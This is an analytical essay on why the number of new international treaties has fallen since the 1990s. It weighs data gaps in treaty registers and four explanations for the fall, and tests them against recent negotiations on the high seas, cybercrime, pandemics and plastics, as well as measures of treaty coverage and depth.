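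Timing is a better explanation for the four treaties from 2012 and 2013 that the article missed. Three of them date from 2013: the Arms Trade Treaty from April, an Asian agreement on dry ports from May and the Minamata Convention from October. The article appeared in 2014, so the count was probably finished before these treaties had reached the database. The Food Assistance Convention of April 2012 is harder to explain this way, but it succeeded a food aid convention of 1999 and may have been counted as a renewal. By reporting three years without a treaty, the article suggested that multilateral treaty-making had practically stopped, when it had only slowed.

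Lag may be a bigger problem for the Global Treaty Database, because its main source after 1945 is the UN Treaty Series. By May 2020, the Secretariat had registered about 7,000 more treaties than it had published, or about seven years' worth at the pace of the 2000s. If the economists worked mainly from published volumes, and the backlog consisted mostly of recent treaties, their figures for the 2010s could be much too low.

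A count from the Treaty Series is especially likely to miss recent multilateral treaties, because they are normally registered only after they enter into force. At the end of 2019, such a count would have missed at least four of the 14 deposited treaties from the 2010s.

A backlog of this size could exaggerate the last years of the decline, but it can't easily explain why the decline began, because governments and officials had almost two decades to catch up on treaties signed in 2002 before the series ended.

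The database has also grown between versions of the paper by Broner, Martin and colleagues, from 68,000 bilateral treaties for 1800 to 2020 in an earlier draft to 71,000 in the version of September 2025. The extra 3,000 would barely affect the trend if they were spread over two centuries, but would make the recent fall noticeably smaller if they were concentrated in the 2010s. Comparing the two versions year by year would show where the difference lies.

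### Treaties that never reach the register

Some treaties are permanently missing, rather than late, because governments never register them. Governments can't invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, but that is a mild penalty for two governments that never expect to take a dispute there.

The best evidence on how many treaties are missing from the UN series comes from the national collections that Broner and colleagues used to fill gaps. The collections added 5,238 American, British and Chinese treaties from after the Second World War that the team had not found in the UN series, or about 8% of all the treaties in the database for that period.

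The true number of unregistered treaties could be lower than 5,238, because some of those counted may be in the UN series under a different year, where the matching program would have failed to recognise them. It could also be higher, because the figure covers only three countries. If other governments are no more diligent about registration, several thousand more treaties are missing.

Missing treaties lower the total in every year, but they create a false decline only if governments register a shrinking share of the treaties they sign. Suppose states keep signing 1,000 treaties a year while the share they register drops from 90% to 70%. Registrations would fall from 900 to 700, or 22%, which is close to the fall in the UN Treaty Series between the 1990s and the 2000s.

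To rule this out, the economists looked at British, American and Chinese sources separately. A government can publish a treaty at home without registering it with the UN, so neither UN backlogs nor non-registration should affect these sources much. The economists found similarly steep declines in all three countries' sources, and in specialist databases of trade agreements, whose compilers draw on the World Trade Organization, trade ministries and regional bodies. The Chinese result is particularly useful because it makes it less likely that treaty-making simply moved from one great power to another. China was gaining influence throughout the period, and by the 2010s much of the world was signing more treaties with China than with the United States.

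The paper reports these checks in one sentence and gives no percentages. National publications also have delays. The checks are therefore good evidence that the fall is real, but they do little to establish its exact size.

*An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) gives figures for one of the three countries, the United States. The United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 1999. From 2000 to 2009 it joined 62, which was 41% fewer and the lowest number since the 1960s.

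Her source, the State Department's *Treaties in Force*, has a different flaw. It lists only treaties that still bind the United States, so it omits those that have ended. Treaties from earlier decades have had more time to end, which may have helped make the 1990s a record. The omission would also make the fall after the 1990s look too small, because treaties from the 1990s have had longer to end than those from the 2000s. Correcting for it would strengthen her finding.

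### Recounting deposited treaties to April 2026

The Secretary-General's list is useful for measuring the recent trend because it includes treaties before they enter into force and adds new ones quickly. The edition of 30 April 2026 already includes a convention on cargo documents dated 15 December 2025. Unlike *Treaties in Force*, the list also keeps treaties that have ended, marking them with an asterisk.

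The recount below uses the United Nations list. Each entry with its own number in the UN chapters counts as one new treaty in the year printed beside it. Amendments, protocols and annexes filed under another treaty's number don't count, and neither do the League of Nations treaties at the end of the list. The last column also leaves out the chapter on commodities, where states regularly replaced one agreement on coffee, cocoa or sugar with another.

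| Period | Pauwelyn and colleagues | Recount | Recount without commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | 50 | 47 |
| 1960s | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| 1970s | 36 | 49 | 37 |
| 1980s | 34 | 38 | 22 |
| 1990s | 37 | 42 | 36 |
| 2000s | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| 2010s | – | 14 | 11 |
| 2020 to April 2026 | – | 5 | 5 |

New deposited treaties fell by two-thirds between the 1990s and the 2010s, from 4.2 a year to 1.4. The rate was 2.6 a year in the 2000s and has been 0.8 since 2020. The decline has been gradual, with 22, 20, 16, 10, 8, 6 and 4 new treaties in successive five-year periods from 1990 to 2024.

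Leaving out commodity treaties makes the 1980s stand out as a quiet decade, with only 22 new treaties, before the number recovered to 36 in the 1990s. The number in the 2000s was no lower than in the 1980s, so treaty-making had already recovered once from a level that low. The 2010s had half as many new treaties as either the 1980s or the 2000s.

The most recent drop is less certain because the numbers are so small. If treaties arrived at random at the 2010s rate, we would expect about nine since January 2020. Five or fewer would occur about one time in eight, so chance alone could explain the difference between the 2010s and the 2020s. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the fall from 42 to 14.

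The rule excludes some important agreements, such as the Paris Agreement and the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But additions to existing treaties also declined, from 30 in the 2000s to 19 in the 2010s and five since then, so states have not simply switched from new treaties to new protocols.

The list also misses treaties that states deposit elsewhere. In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021) names four recent agreements on the law of the sea: one on wrecks from 2007, one on port inspections from 2009, one on the safety of fishing vessels from 2012 and one on Arctic fishing from 2018. None of them is on the Secretary-General's list, which has no new treaties for 2007 or 2009. A zero on this list therefore does not necessarily mean that states made no treaties that year.

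### Thirty-four in a decade or in a year

Kravik, who works at the Norwegian foreign ministry, opens his article with a much larger fall. He writes that the number of multilateral treaties deposited each year has averaged "below two" since 2000, and was "never below 34 in any year" in the five decades before.

The first half of Kravik's sentence is correct. The recount has 40 new treaties from 2000 to 2020, or 1.9 a year. The second half almost certainly comes from Pauwelyn and colleagues. After giving their totals for each decade, they wrote that "in the preceding five decades it had never been below 34," meaning 34 per decade. Kravik gives this as 34 per year and compares it with a figure that is annual.

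| | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kravik's comparison | at least 34 a year | below 2 a year | more than 94% |
| Pauwelyn and colleagues' counts | 3.6 a year | 2 a year | 44% |

The figure of at least 34 treaties a year can't be right, because over 50 years it would add up to at least 1,700 treaties. Pauwelyn and colleagues mention in a footnote that the entire register had 507 when they were writing.

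The mistake barely weakens Kravik's own argument, which rests on case studies of negotiations over armed conflict, cyberspace and outer space. It matters more when others cite the sentence as a measure of the decline. According to the correct figures, multilateral treaty-making fell by a little under half between the second half of the twentieth century and the 2000s, while the sentence implies that it suddenly almost stopped.

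Charts can cause the same confusion in the other direction. A blog post titled *Trends in environmental treaty-making* (2019) reproduces a graph from the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements, which shows a small surge in the 1890s and a huge jump in the 1950s. Each point covers ten years up to 1950 and five years after that. A point after 1950 therefore represents twice as many agreements a year as a point at the same height before 1950, so comparing heights alone underestimates the jump by half.

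## Deciding whether fewer new treaties mean less cooperation

Governments might be making fewer treaties because they cooperate less, because they have less left to agree on, or because they now cooperate in ways that treaty registers don't record. Scholars have proposed four main explanations for the decline, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | Why states make fewer new treaties | What we would expect to see |
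|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Treaties already cover most subjects | Few attempts at new treaties, except on new problems |
| Substitution | Governments use non-binding agreements and other tools instead | Non-binding agreements increasing as treaties decline |
| Deadlock | Powerful states can't agree on binding rules | Many attempts that fail because powerful states oppose them |
| Loss of a dominant power | No country is strong enough to bring the others into line | Treaty-making that rises and falls with the strongest country's lead |

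If saturation or substitution is right, cooperation could be as strong as ever. Under the other two explanations it has weakened.

A single explanation may not account for the decline in both bilateral and multilateral treaties. Bilateral treaties make up 96% of the fall in the number of treaties in the UN Treaty Series between the 1990s and the 2000s. A dispute between the United States and China can block a global convention, but it doesn't obviously prevent two other countries, such as Peru and Portugal, from signing a tax treaty.

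### Subjects that treaties already cover

*Treaty Stasis* (2014), an essay by a lawyer who designs international agreements, argues that a shift from multilateral treaties to bilateral and non-binding alternatives can be a sign of success. It draws heavily on space law. States concluded five space treaties between 1967 and 1979, then adopted non-binding texts, such as principles on remote sensing in 1986 and recommendations on national legislation in 2013. On this view, the treaties settled the basic rules, and governments needed only to fill in the details.

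Pauwelyn and colleagues accept that saturation partly explains the decline in new treaties. They write that multilateral treaties exist on most major issues, and that recent breakthroughs came only on issues that had none. Their example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

Saturation could also explain some of the bilateral decline. Two countries usually need only one extradition treaty, so as more pairs sign one, fewer pairs still need one. The need for treaties on some other subjects doesn't run out in this way. A country that borrowed last year may borrow again next year, and the new loan needs a new agreement. Lending and financing make up 21% of the treaties that Broner and colleagues collected, and development aid another 8%. If saturation caused the bilateral decline, treaties on extradition and borders should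 have fallen much faster than loan agreements. Researchers could check this with the Global Treaty Database, which records a date and a subject for each treaty.

The number of new investment treaties dropped markedly from the late 2000s. Saturation seems to be part of the reason, because two countries rarely need more than one investment treaty with each other. Some governments have also withdrawn from existing treaties, which suggests that dissatisfaction played a part.

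The main evidence against saturation is that states keep trying to make new treaties and failing. For this reason Kravik, the Norwegian official who studied stalled negotiations, calls the idea of general saturation "somewhat exaggerated". He also describes space law less favorably than *Treaty Stasis* does. In 1993 the General Assembly asked its space committee to treat orbiting debris as a priority. Many people called for binding rules, but the guidelines the committee produced in 2007 were voluntary and widely considered inadequate. If the existing treaties had been enough, few people would have called for a new one.

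Saturation also doesn't explain why amendments and protocols to existing treaties have declined along with new treaties. If the world already had the treaties it needed, it should still need at least as many amendments and protocols as before.

### Cooperation that leaves no treaty

Pauwelyn and colleagues put more weight on substitution. They coordinated a project with over 40 scholars and 30 case studies on what they call informal international lawmaking. The term covers cooperation between public authorities that avoids treaties, traditional international organisations or the usual diplomats. Their examples include:

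- the Financial Stability Board and the G20, which coordinate economic policy
- the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of conventional arms
- the Kimberley scheme on conflict diamonds
- the International Competition Network, which links competition authorities
- a conference that harmonises the registration of medicines

Governments have regulated finance, competition and the internet through informal rules from the start. In most of these areas, according to the article, nobody discusses a treaty. Informal rules are easier to revise when technology or markets change. They can also be strict in practice, and the article reports that governments expect better compliance with some financial and medical-device standards than with many treaties.

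Some governments prefer informal agreements as a matter of policy. Before negotiating a treaty, German ministries must check whether they could achieve the same goal without one. Canada's policy says that a non-binding instrument is often preferable for routine or technical matters. Policies like these affect both bilateral and multilateral agreements, so a shift to informal agreements has an advantage, as an explanation for the fall in new treaties, over explanations that concern only the great powers.

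States can also make rules through the treaties they already have, and a count of new treaties misses these decisions. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer 2014) describes the regular meetings of a treaty's members as a kind of international legislature. The Stockholm Convention, for example, restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals. It already contains default rules for any chemical its members decide to add, so they don't have to negotiate a new treaty. Members of the Ramsar Convention used non-binding decisions to shift its emphasis from protecting listed wetlands to the "wise use" of all wetlands in their territory.

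A drawback of this method is that a treaty's standing members can't easily exclude each other, whereas a group of willing states can write an ordinary treaty without the unwilling ones. When the members of the International Criminal Court negotiated amendments on the crime of aggression in 2010, they needed consensus in practice. States that wanted weaker amendments won concessions, although some of them probably never intended to ratify. Meyer sees non-binding decisions as a safety valve, because a reluctant state may let one through even if it would block a binding rule.

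Substitution is hard to tell from deadlock in a treaty register. A government may choose a non-binding agreement because it works better or because somebody vetoed the treaty, and the register looks the same either way. To tell them apart, we need to know what the negotiators originally wanted. The space debris guidelines look like a fallback, while the international standards for banks look more like a first choice.

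Non-binding agreements can also lead to treaties. States adopted a voluntary plan against illegal fishing in 2001. In 2006 a review conference recommended binding standards for port inspections, and states adopted them in 2009.

The evidence that other forms of cooperation have replaced treaties consists mostly of individual cases rather than counts. The duty to register agreements with the UN applies only to treaties, so non-binding agreements have no comparable register. Pauwelyn and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization had fewer than 10,000 standards in 2000 and more than 19,000 about a decade later. But technical standards are very different from agreements between governments, and few of them can have replaced treaties.

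To offset the entire fall in the UN Treaty Series between the 1990s and the 2000s, governments would have had to make about 320 extra non-binding agreements a year. If all of these were bilateral, each of 193 states would have made three or four more a year, which a foreign ministry could easily do without anyone outside noticing. A shift from treaties to non-binding agreements could therefore explain most of the bilateral decline, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it does.

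### Failed talks and the law of the sea

The case for deadlock rests on negotiations that states began but couldn't finish. Kravik looked at fields where existing law had obvious gaps and found that most attempts to fill those gaps with a treaty had failed.

One attempt concerned the law of war, which has few rules on detention in civil wars and weak ways to check compliance. In 2011 states asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to propose solutions. Many governments were open to binding rules, but Russia, Iran, Israel, the United States, India and Pakistan firmly opposed them. States next asked for a non-binding result, then gave up on that too when they couldn't agree how to proceed.

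The two main camps disagreed about rules for cyberspace. In 2012, Russia, China and Iran tried to revise a telecommunications treaty to give governments more control over the internet. The United States, Canada and several European countries opposed the changes, and only 89 of 190 members signed the revised version, leaving the world with two sets of rules. Russia has also called for a convention on state conduct in cyberspace, while Western governments prefer to apply existing law.

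States have concluded no multilateral treaty on outer space since 1979. Russia and China proposed a ban on placing weapons there in 2008, and the United States dismissed the proposal as a ploy to gain a military advantage. The General Assembly's legal committee, which helped to write many earlier treaties, concluded its last one in 2005. It has been working on a general convention against terrorism since 2000.

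Kravik concludes that the main obstacle is that the traditional great powers cannot agree on binding rules. Smaller states still want treaties and sometimes make them on their own, as with the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

Great-power rivalry is old, which weakens this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the space treaties during the Cold War. Kravik concedes that rivalry doesn't seem worse now than it was then. He suggests the difference is that power has spread to more countries, which makes it harder for the United States and its allies to get the treaties they want. This is plausible, but his case studies are better at showing that great powers opposed treaties than at showing why they did so more often after 2000.

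The law of the sea is the exception, as the recent treaties on wrecks, port inspections, fishing-vessel safety and Arctic fishing show. The wrecks convention is useful to compare with the space debris guidelines because both deal with abandoned objects and raise similar questions about liability, permission and insurance. States completed both in the same year, but only the wrecks convention is binding. General hostility between great powers can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

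Kravik gives three reasons for the exception:

1. Almost all states, including the great powers, accept the basic rules of the law of the sea. They argue about who owns an island, for example, but they do so within those rules.
2. The law spreads rights and duties fairly evenly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states control over huge areas of water, so a treaty among small and medium-sized states can matter even if larger ones stay out. That gives the larger ones a reason to take part.
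3. Negotiators have avoided established forums that decide only by consensus, where a single reluctant state can stop everything.

The second reason seems the most convincing. The third is weaker than it looks, because states adopted the port inspection agreement by consensus. In 2015 a UN working group also recommended, by consensus, a binding treaty on high seas biodiversity, although the United States, Japan and Russia had wanted wording that left room for a non-binding one. Consensus may be less of an obstacle when reluctant states know the others could go ahead without them.

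The Arctic fishing agreement suggests another reason. Russia, China and the United States all joined the negotiations when they agreed on little else. The agreement was pre-emptive, so no fleet had to give up an existing catch.

### Whether treaties need a dominant power

Broner and colleagues propose a different cause, which could apply to both bilateral and multilateral treaties. In their model, a very large economy is such an attractive trading partner that other countries adopt policies similar to its own. This also makes their policies more similar to each other's, and they sign treaties in the process. When a second power grows large enough to choose different policies, this alignment can break up.

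To test whether dominant powers generate treaties, the economists compared each country's share of the new treaties signed in each decade with its score on the Global Power Index, which combines military, economic, technological, diplomatic and population data. After controlling for population, exports and differences between countries that don't change over time, they found that being a dominant power raised a country's share by 5 to 8 percentage points. This is a large effect, since even the greatest powers sign only 10% to 25% of a decade's treaties.

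But a country's share of treaties doesn't show whether the world total is rising or falling. If a dominant power signs 200 of the world's 1,000 treaties in one decade and 100 of 500 in the next, its share stays at 20% even though treaty-making has halved. The regression also removes anything that affects all countries in the same decade, including a worldwide collapse in treaty-making. It supports the claim that treaties cluster around dominant powers, but it doesn't test whether the decline of those powers reduces the total.

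Denemark and Hoffmann found that treaty-making grew independently of dominant powers. This contradicts the economists' finding less than it seems to, because Denemark and Hoffmann studied how many multilateral treaties states made, while the economists' regression measures who signed treaties, most of them bilateral. A dominant power could be a party to a large share of the world's treaties without increasing their number.

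The table gives a more direct test by comparing the power index with the number of new treaties in the Global Treaty Database over time. A lead of 100% means the strongest country scored twice as high on the index as the second.

| Period | Lead of the strongest country | New treaties a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 19th century | Britain, over 100% | rose from under 5 to about 80 |
| Late 19th century to 1914 | eroded quickly | rose from about 80 to almost 200 |
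| 1918–1944 | five countries roughly equal | averaged 195 |
| Cold War | United States, 100% to 200% | grew rapidly, then dipped in the 1980s |
| 1990s | United States, up to 400% | peaked at about 1,300 |
| After 2001 | fell to under 100% by 2022 | fell steeply |

The last two rows fit the theory well. The growth in the first row and during the Cold War also fits, although almost any theory of steady growth would predict it. The two remaining rows count against the theory. Treaty-making more than doubled while Britain was losing its lead. Between 1918 and 1944, when no country dominated, states signed about as many treaties a year as at the pre-war peak, even though the average includes most of the Second World War. The League of Nations register was probably more complete than the earlier archives, so the interwar figure may be too high by comparison. Even so, the figure gives no sign that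 treaty-making depended on a dominant country.

The timing of the recent decline also fits poorly with the idea that dominance generates multilateral treaties. If it did, the 1990s, when the American lead reached its record, should have produced by far the most. But by Pauwelyn and colleagues' count, states deposited only one more new treaty with the UN in that decade than in the 1950s, and multilateral treaty-making had started to fall before 2001.

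The theory is hard to refute, because a rising power in the model can either strengthen the existing order by joining it or weaken it by leaving. Broner and colleagues are more persuasive about who signs with whom, including the shift from the United States towards China, while Denemark and Hoffmann are more persuasive about how many multilateral treaties states make, at least before 2000.

### Four negotiations since Kravik's forecast

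Kravik predicted in 2021 that, until the great powers found a new way to cooperate, "new multilateral treaties with actual regulatory effect will only rarely emerge". We can check this prediction against four large negotiations. The table shows where they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Negotiation | Adopted | Signatories | Parties or ratifications | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seas biodiversity | 19 June 2023 | 145 | 100 | since 17 January 2026 |
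| Cybercrime | 24 December 2024 | 95 | 3 of the 40 needed | no |
| Pandemics | 20 May 2025 | not yet open | none | no |
| Plastics | no agreed text | none | none | no |

The high seas treaty is the only one of the four in force, and Kravik expected it to succeed. During the final stage of the talks, he wrote that a binding agreement was "all but certain". The treaty gained its hundred parties without the United States.

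Kravik was less accurate about cybercrime. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to begin negotiating a cybercrime treaty. Most Western governments opposed this because they feared a new treaty would help repressive states. Kravik thought it highly unlikely that many countries would take part beyond those that had voted in favour. But the General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi the following October, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

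The UN convention against cybercrime had 95 signatories by early November 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). They include China and Iran, but also Britain, France and Canada. The United States says it is still reviewing the text, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE objects that the convention could require states to share data about any offence that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes political speech.

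Signing commits a government to little, however, and few governments have ratified the convention. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) explains that it enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Vietnam became the third state to ratify on 17 April 2026, and more than six months later the total was still three. The high seas treaty took two years from opening to reach sixty ratifications. To reach forty in the same time, the cybercrime convention would need 37 more by October 2027. Kravik underestimated how many states would sign, but the convention is not yet binding.

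The pandemic talks have stalled at an unusual point. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports that its assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. In May 2026 they extended the talks by up to a year, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

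The annex is meant to ensure that countries where a dangerous pathogen appears quickly share samples and genetic data, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments in return. Developed countries want to let users access genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody would then know which company had used the data, so developing countries would have no reliable way to claim the benefits they were due.

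*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported some convergence after another round in September, but no consensus, even on parts of the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the current target as May 2027. A register that used adoption dates would count the Pandemic Agreement as a success of 2025, although no state has been able to sign it.

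Negotiators haven't yet adopted a plastics treaty. The UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty in March 2022, with a two-year timetable. EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* lists four sessions by April 2024, followed by a fifth that was meant to complete the negotiations. The fifth session was held in two parts, in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025, and both ended without a treaty. The chair resigned, and delegates met for a day in February 2026 to elect a replacement.

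The new chair told The New Indian Express that members had "widely differing views" on limiting production and hazardous chemicals (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*). He still wants a treaty that every member supports. In October, he thought a deal was possible at the next formal session in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

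The treaty may be weaker as a result. SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) described campaigners' complaints in August that an informal text from the chair had diluted key measures. Ocean Conservancy's December press release, *A Gut Punch*, condemned a revised version for giving up on reducing plastics. That version excludes hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastic, from at least part of the treaty's scope.

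### The explanation that fits best

Kravik's forecast has held up well so far. Only one of the four negotiations has produced a treaty in force, and that treaty is in the field he named as the exception. But four prominent cases are a small sample, and "rarely" is loose enough to fit many outcomes.

These negotiations fit deadlock better than the other explanations. Saturation predicts that states should still succeed where no treaty exists, but talks on a global plastic pollution treaty have failed to produce one. Substitution predicts that governments will settle for something non-binding when a treaty proves difficult, but the plastics and pandemic negotiators have spent years insisting on binding texts. Two of the treaties were also adopted and widely signed without American ratification, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that treaties need a dominant power behind them.

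The cases give less support to Kravik's view that great-power rivalry is the main cause of the deadlock. China, Britain and France all signed the cybercrime convention. The main split over the pandemic annex is between richer and poorer countries, which disagree about what each should give up. The plastics talks are stuck on whether to limit production, and their chair is seeking unanimous support. It may be more accurate to say that many governments now have enough power to hold out for better terms, and that consensus rules let them do so.

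None of this explains why states sign so many fewer bilateral treaties. The best candidate explanation is that they are replacing treaties with non-binding agreements. Governments have adopted policies that favour such agreements, and a shift of only a few per country each year would account for the decline. The case for deadlock is much stronger for multilateral treaties, where there are records of specific proposals, who opposed them and which talks failed.

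## Weighing treaties by subject, membership, demands and departures

These explanations all concern a total that counts every treaty equally. To interpret the decline, we need to know what the treaties were about, how much of the relevant activity their members accounted for, and how much the treaties demanded of them. We also need to subtract the treaties that have ended, since counts of new treaties don't reflect those endings.

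### What the total adds together

Broner and colleagues sorted the Global Treaty Database into 22 subjects, plus a category for everything else. These are some of them:

| Subject | Treaties | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lending and financing | 16,446 | 21.40% |
| Trade | 7,555 | 9.83% |
| Transport and infrastructure | 5,831 | 7.59% |
| Military alliances and peace | 3,397 | 4.42% |
| Taxation | 3,223 | 4.19% |
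| Environment, climate and animal protection | 1,830 | 2.38% |
| Nuclear energy, weapons and non-proliferation | 1,438 | 1.87% |
| Human rights | 561 | 0.73% |
| Outer space | 360 | 0.47% |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, counts the same as a loan agreement for a power station. If governments had signed 10% fewer loan agreements, the database would have 1,645 fewer treaties, a loss larger than all its nuclear treaties combined. The total therefore measures economic diplomacy fairly well but arms control very poorly. Economic subjects make up 60% of the database and 65% of the treaties signed after the Second World War.

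Even the nuclear category is a poor measure of arms control, because it includes civil nuclear energy. An agreement to supply reactor fuel counts alongside the NPT. The economists also allowed only one subject per treaty, because their language model made more mistakes when it could assign several. A loan to build a reactor could plausibly have gone under either lending or nuclear energy.

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate series for each subject, so that nobody has to decide how many loans count as much as one arms treaty. The weakness is that the yearly counts can be small. If all 1,438 nuclear treaties date from after 1945, states signed about 19 a year, so a few more or fewer fuel agreements could look like a trend.

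### Members and what they account for

For a treaty that limits something, the number of members can be misleading. A better measure is coverage:

coverage = amount of the activity by members ÷ amount of the activity by all countries

The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that a treaty can demand a lot of its members while major military powers stay out. In November 2006, states reviewing an existing convention on conventional weapons couldn't agree to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. A group of willing governments then started separate talks, and in 2008 they adopted a treaty that bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not join.

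About 110 states, or 57% of the UN's members, now belong to the convention. But according to Kravik, the major producers and users that stayed out of the talks held around 90% of the world's stockpile. Even if every country in the talks later joined, the treaty would have covered at most about 10% of the stockpile.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a more extreme case. Kravik writes that 122 states took part in the negotiations, which ended in July 2017. None of them had nuclear weapons. Most NATO countries stayed out too, as did Japan, Australia and South Korea. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them owns any warheads, so the treaty's coverage is zero.

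Almost half of the International Telecommunication Union's members signed its revised telecommunications rules in 2012, but Kravik notes that the parties account for a relatively small share of global internet traffic.

One problem with coverage is that it falls when a disarmament treaty works. A country that destroys its cluster bombs after joining no longer holds any of the world's stockpile, so a treaty whose members all comply will eventually have zero coverage. Measuring each country's share just before the treaty opened for signature solves this.

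Preventive treaties are harder to score. The Arctic fishing agreement was pre-emptive, so there was no fishing to divide among countries. The NPT mainly stops countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, which a share of existing warheads doesn't measure. For treaties like these, it would be better to estimate which countries could take up the activity and count how many of them have joined.

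Coverage also doesn't measure a treaty's effect on countries outside it. Kravik expects the cluster munitions ban to stigmatise the weapon, although he thinks its regulatory effect will remain limited. Opinions differ more on the nuclear ban, which some writers he cites regard as historic and others call grandstanding that could undermine the NPT.

Coverage matters most for treaties such as arms control agreements, where non-members can undo what members achieve. For a coordination treaty such as a postal convention, the number of members is a reasonable measure of success.

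### Coding what a treaty demands

The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers usually estimate depth from the treaty's text.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN Treaty Series. She put the agreements on each subject in random order, then checked them one by one against five exclusion rules. These ruled out, for example, agreements too vague for anyone to observe whether a state had kept them, and agreements between a single state and an international organisation. Her 2009 sample had 145 agreements, about half of them economic.

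Two coders read each agreement separately and answered more than 500 questions about its design, such as whether it provides for monitoring, how it handles disputes and how a state can leave. Their training took nine months. They typically disagreed on about 4% of the questions with numerical answers, which suggests that trained readers can record a treaty's contents quite reliably.

Researchers other than these coders judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, using background research as well as the text. In 27% of the sample, they found an enforcement problem, meaning that the parties had an incentive to break the agreement. One example was a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden to reduce pollution in the strait between them. Both countries wanted cleaner water, but towns and factories could save money by continuing to discharge waste.

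This figure suggests that only around a quarter of treaties give each side a reason to cheat, as an arms limit does. The true proportion in the full register may well be lower, because Koremenos excluded the vaguest agreements and sampled only four subjects.

The coders also rated each agreement's precision, which is easy to confuse with depth. They rated a 1982 tax convention between Italy and Australia as very precise, though few people would say it demands more than the Genocide Convention, which they rated as very vague because it doesn't spell out what states must do to prevent or punish genocide.

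DESTA, the trade agreement collection that Broner and colleagues used to check their own coverage, has an index that comes closer to measuring depth. It scores each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point for removing nearly all tariffs between the members and one for substantive provisions on each of six other subjects: services, investment, product standards, government procurement, competition and intellectual property. A second version of the index uses a more detailed list of 48 items.

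The index is easy to reproduce, and it separates a narrow tariff deal from an agreement that covers domestic regulation. But each of the seven items counts equally, however hard it is for a government to comply. A chapter can also earn a point even if it mostly repeats commitments the members have already made at the World Trade Organization.

Results can also depend on how researchers combine the items. Koremenos tested whether agreements that leave more unsaid are more likely to send disputes to a court or arbitrator. She measured each agreement's completeness from its length, precision, annexes, references to other agreements and the complexity of the problem. When she simply added these up, the correlation between completeness and the use of courts or arbitrators was close to zero, at −0.03. When she combined the same answers about the same agreements using factor analysis, a statistical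 method that looks for what the items have in common, the correlation was −0.45. Anyone who claims that treaties have become deeper or shallower should therefore show that the result holds when the items are combined differently.

All of these methods are limited because a treaty's text shows what states promised, but not what they would have done anyway. A country with no plans to build a weapon gives up nothing by signing a strict ban on it, but coders would still record the treaty as very demanding. The methods also miss informal agreements, which Koremenos left out, and later decisions by members to tighten a treaty's rules.

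Because of these problems, it would be a mistake to multiply each treaty's coverage by its depth score and add up the results across treaties. A trade agreement that scores 6 isn't twice as deep as one that scores 3. The scores are more useful for ranking similar treaties, or for checking whether new treaties on a subject demand as much as older ones.

Investment treaties are well suited to that kind of check because UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, has coded the texts of almost 3,000 of them. Older ones mainly protected foreign companies from unfair treatment and expropriation. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) finds protection provisions in 98% of the treaties signed up to 2010 but in only 62% of those signed from 2021 to 2025. Between the same two groups, the share with provisions to make investing easier, such as publishing the rules or simplifying procedures,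 rose from 14% to 77%.

Enforcement has weakened too. Many older treaties allow a foreign investor to take the host government to international arbitration. According to UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025), 43% of the treaties signed from 2020 to 2024 don't allow this. A typical new treaty exposes governments to fewer arbitration claims than a typical treaty from the 1990s.

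### Reservations and escape clauses

When a state joins a treaty, it can reduce its obligations by making a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. In Koremenos's sample, 11 agreements (about 8%) had reservations. Eight were about human rights and three were about security, while the economic and environmental agreements had none. In nearly half of the 11, a reservation completely freed a state from a provision.

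Reservations reduce both coverage and depth. Suppose a treaty's members account for 80% of an activity, and one member, responsible for 30% of the activity, has a reservation exempting it from the main limit. The limit then covers only 50% of the activity, although the number of members hasn't changed.

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets any member suspend an obligation or leave in certain circumstances. The NPT, for example, allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal under this clause in 2003.

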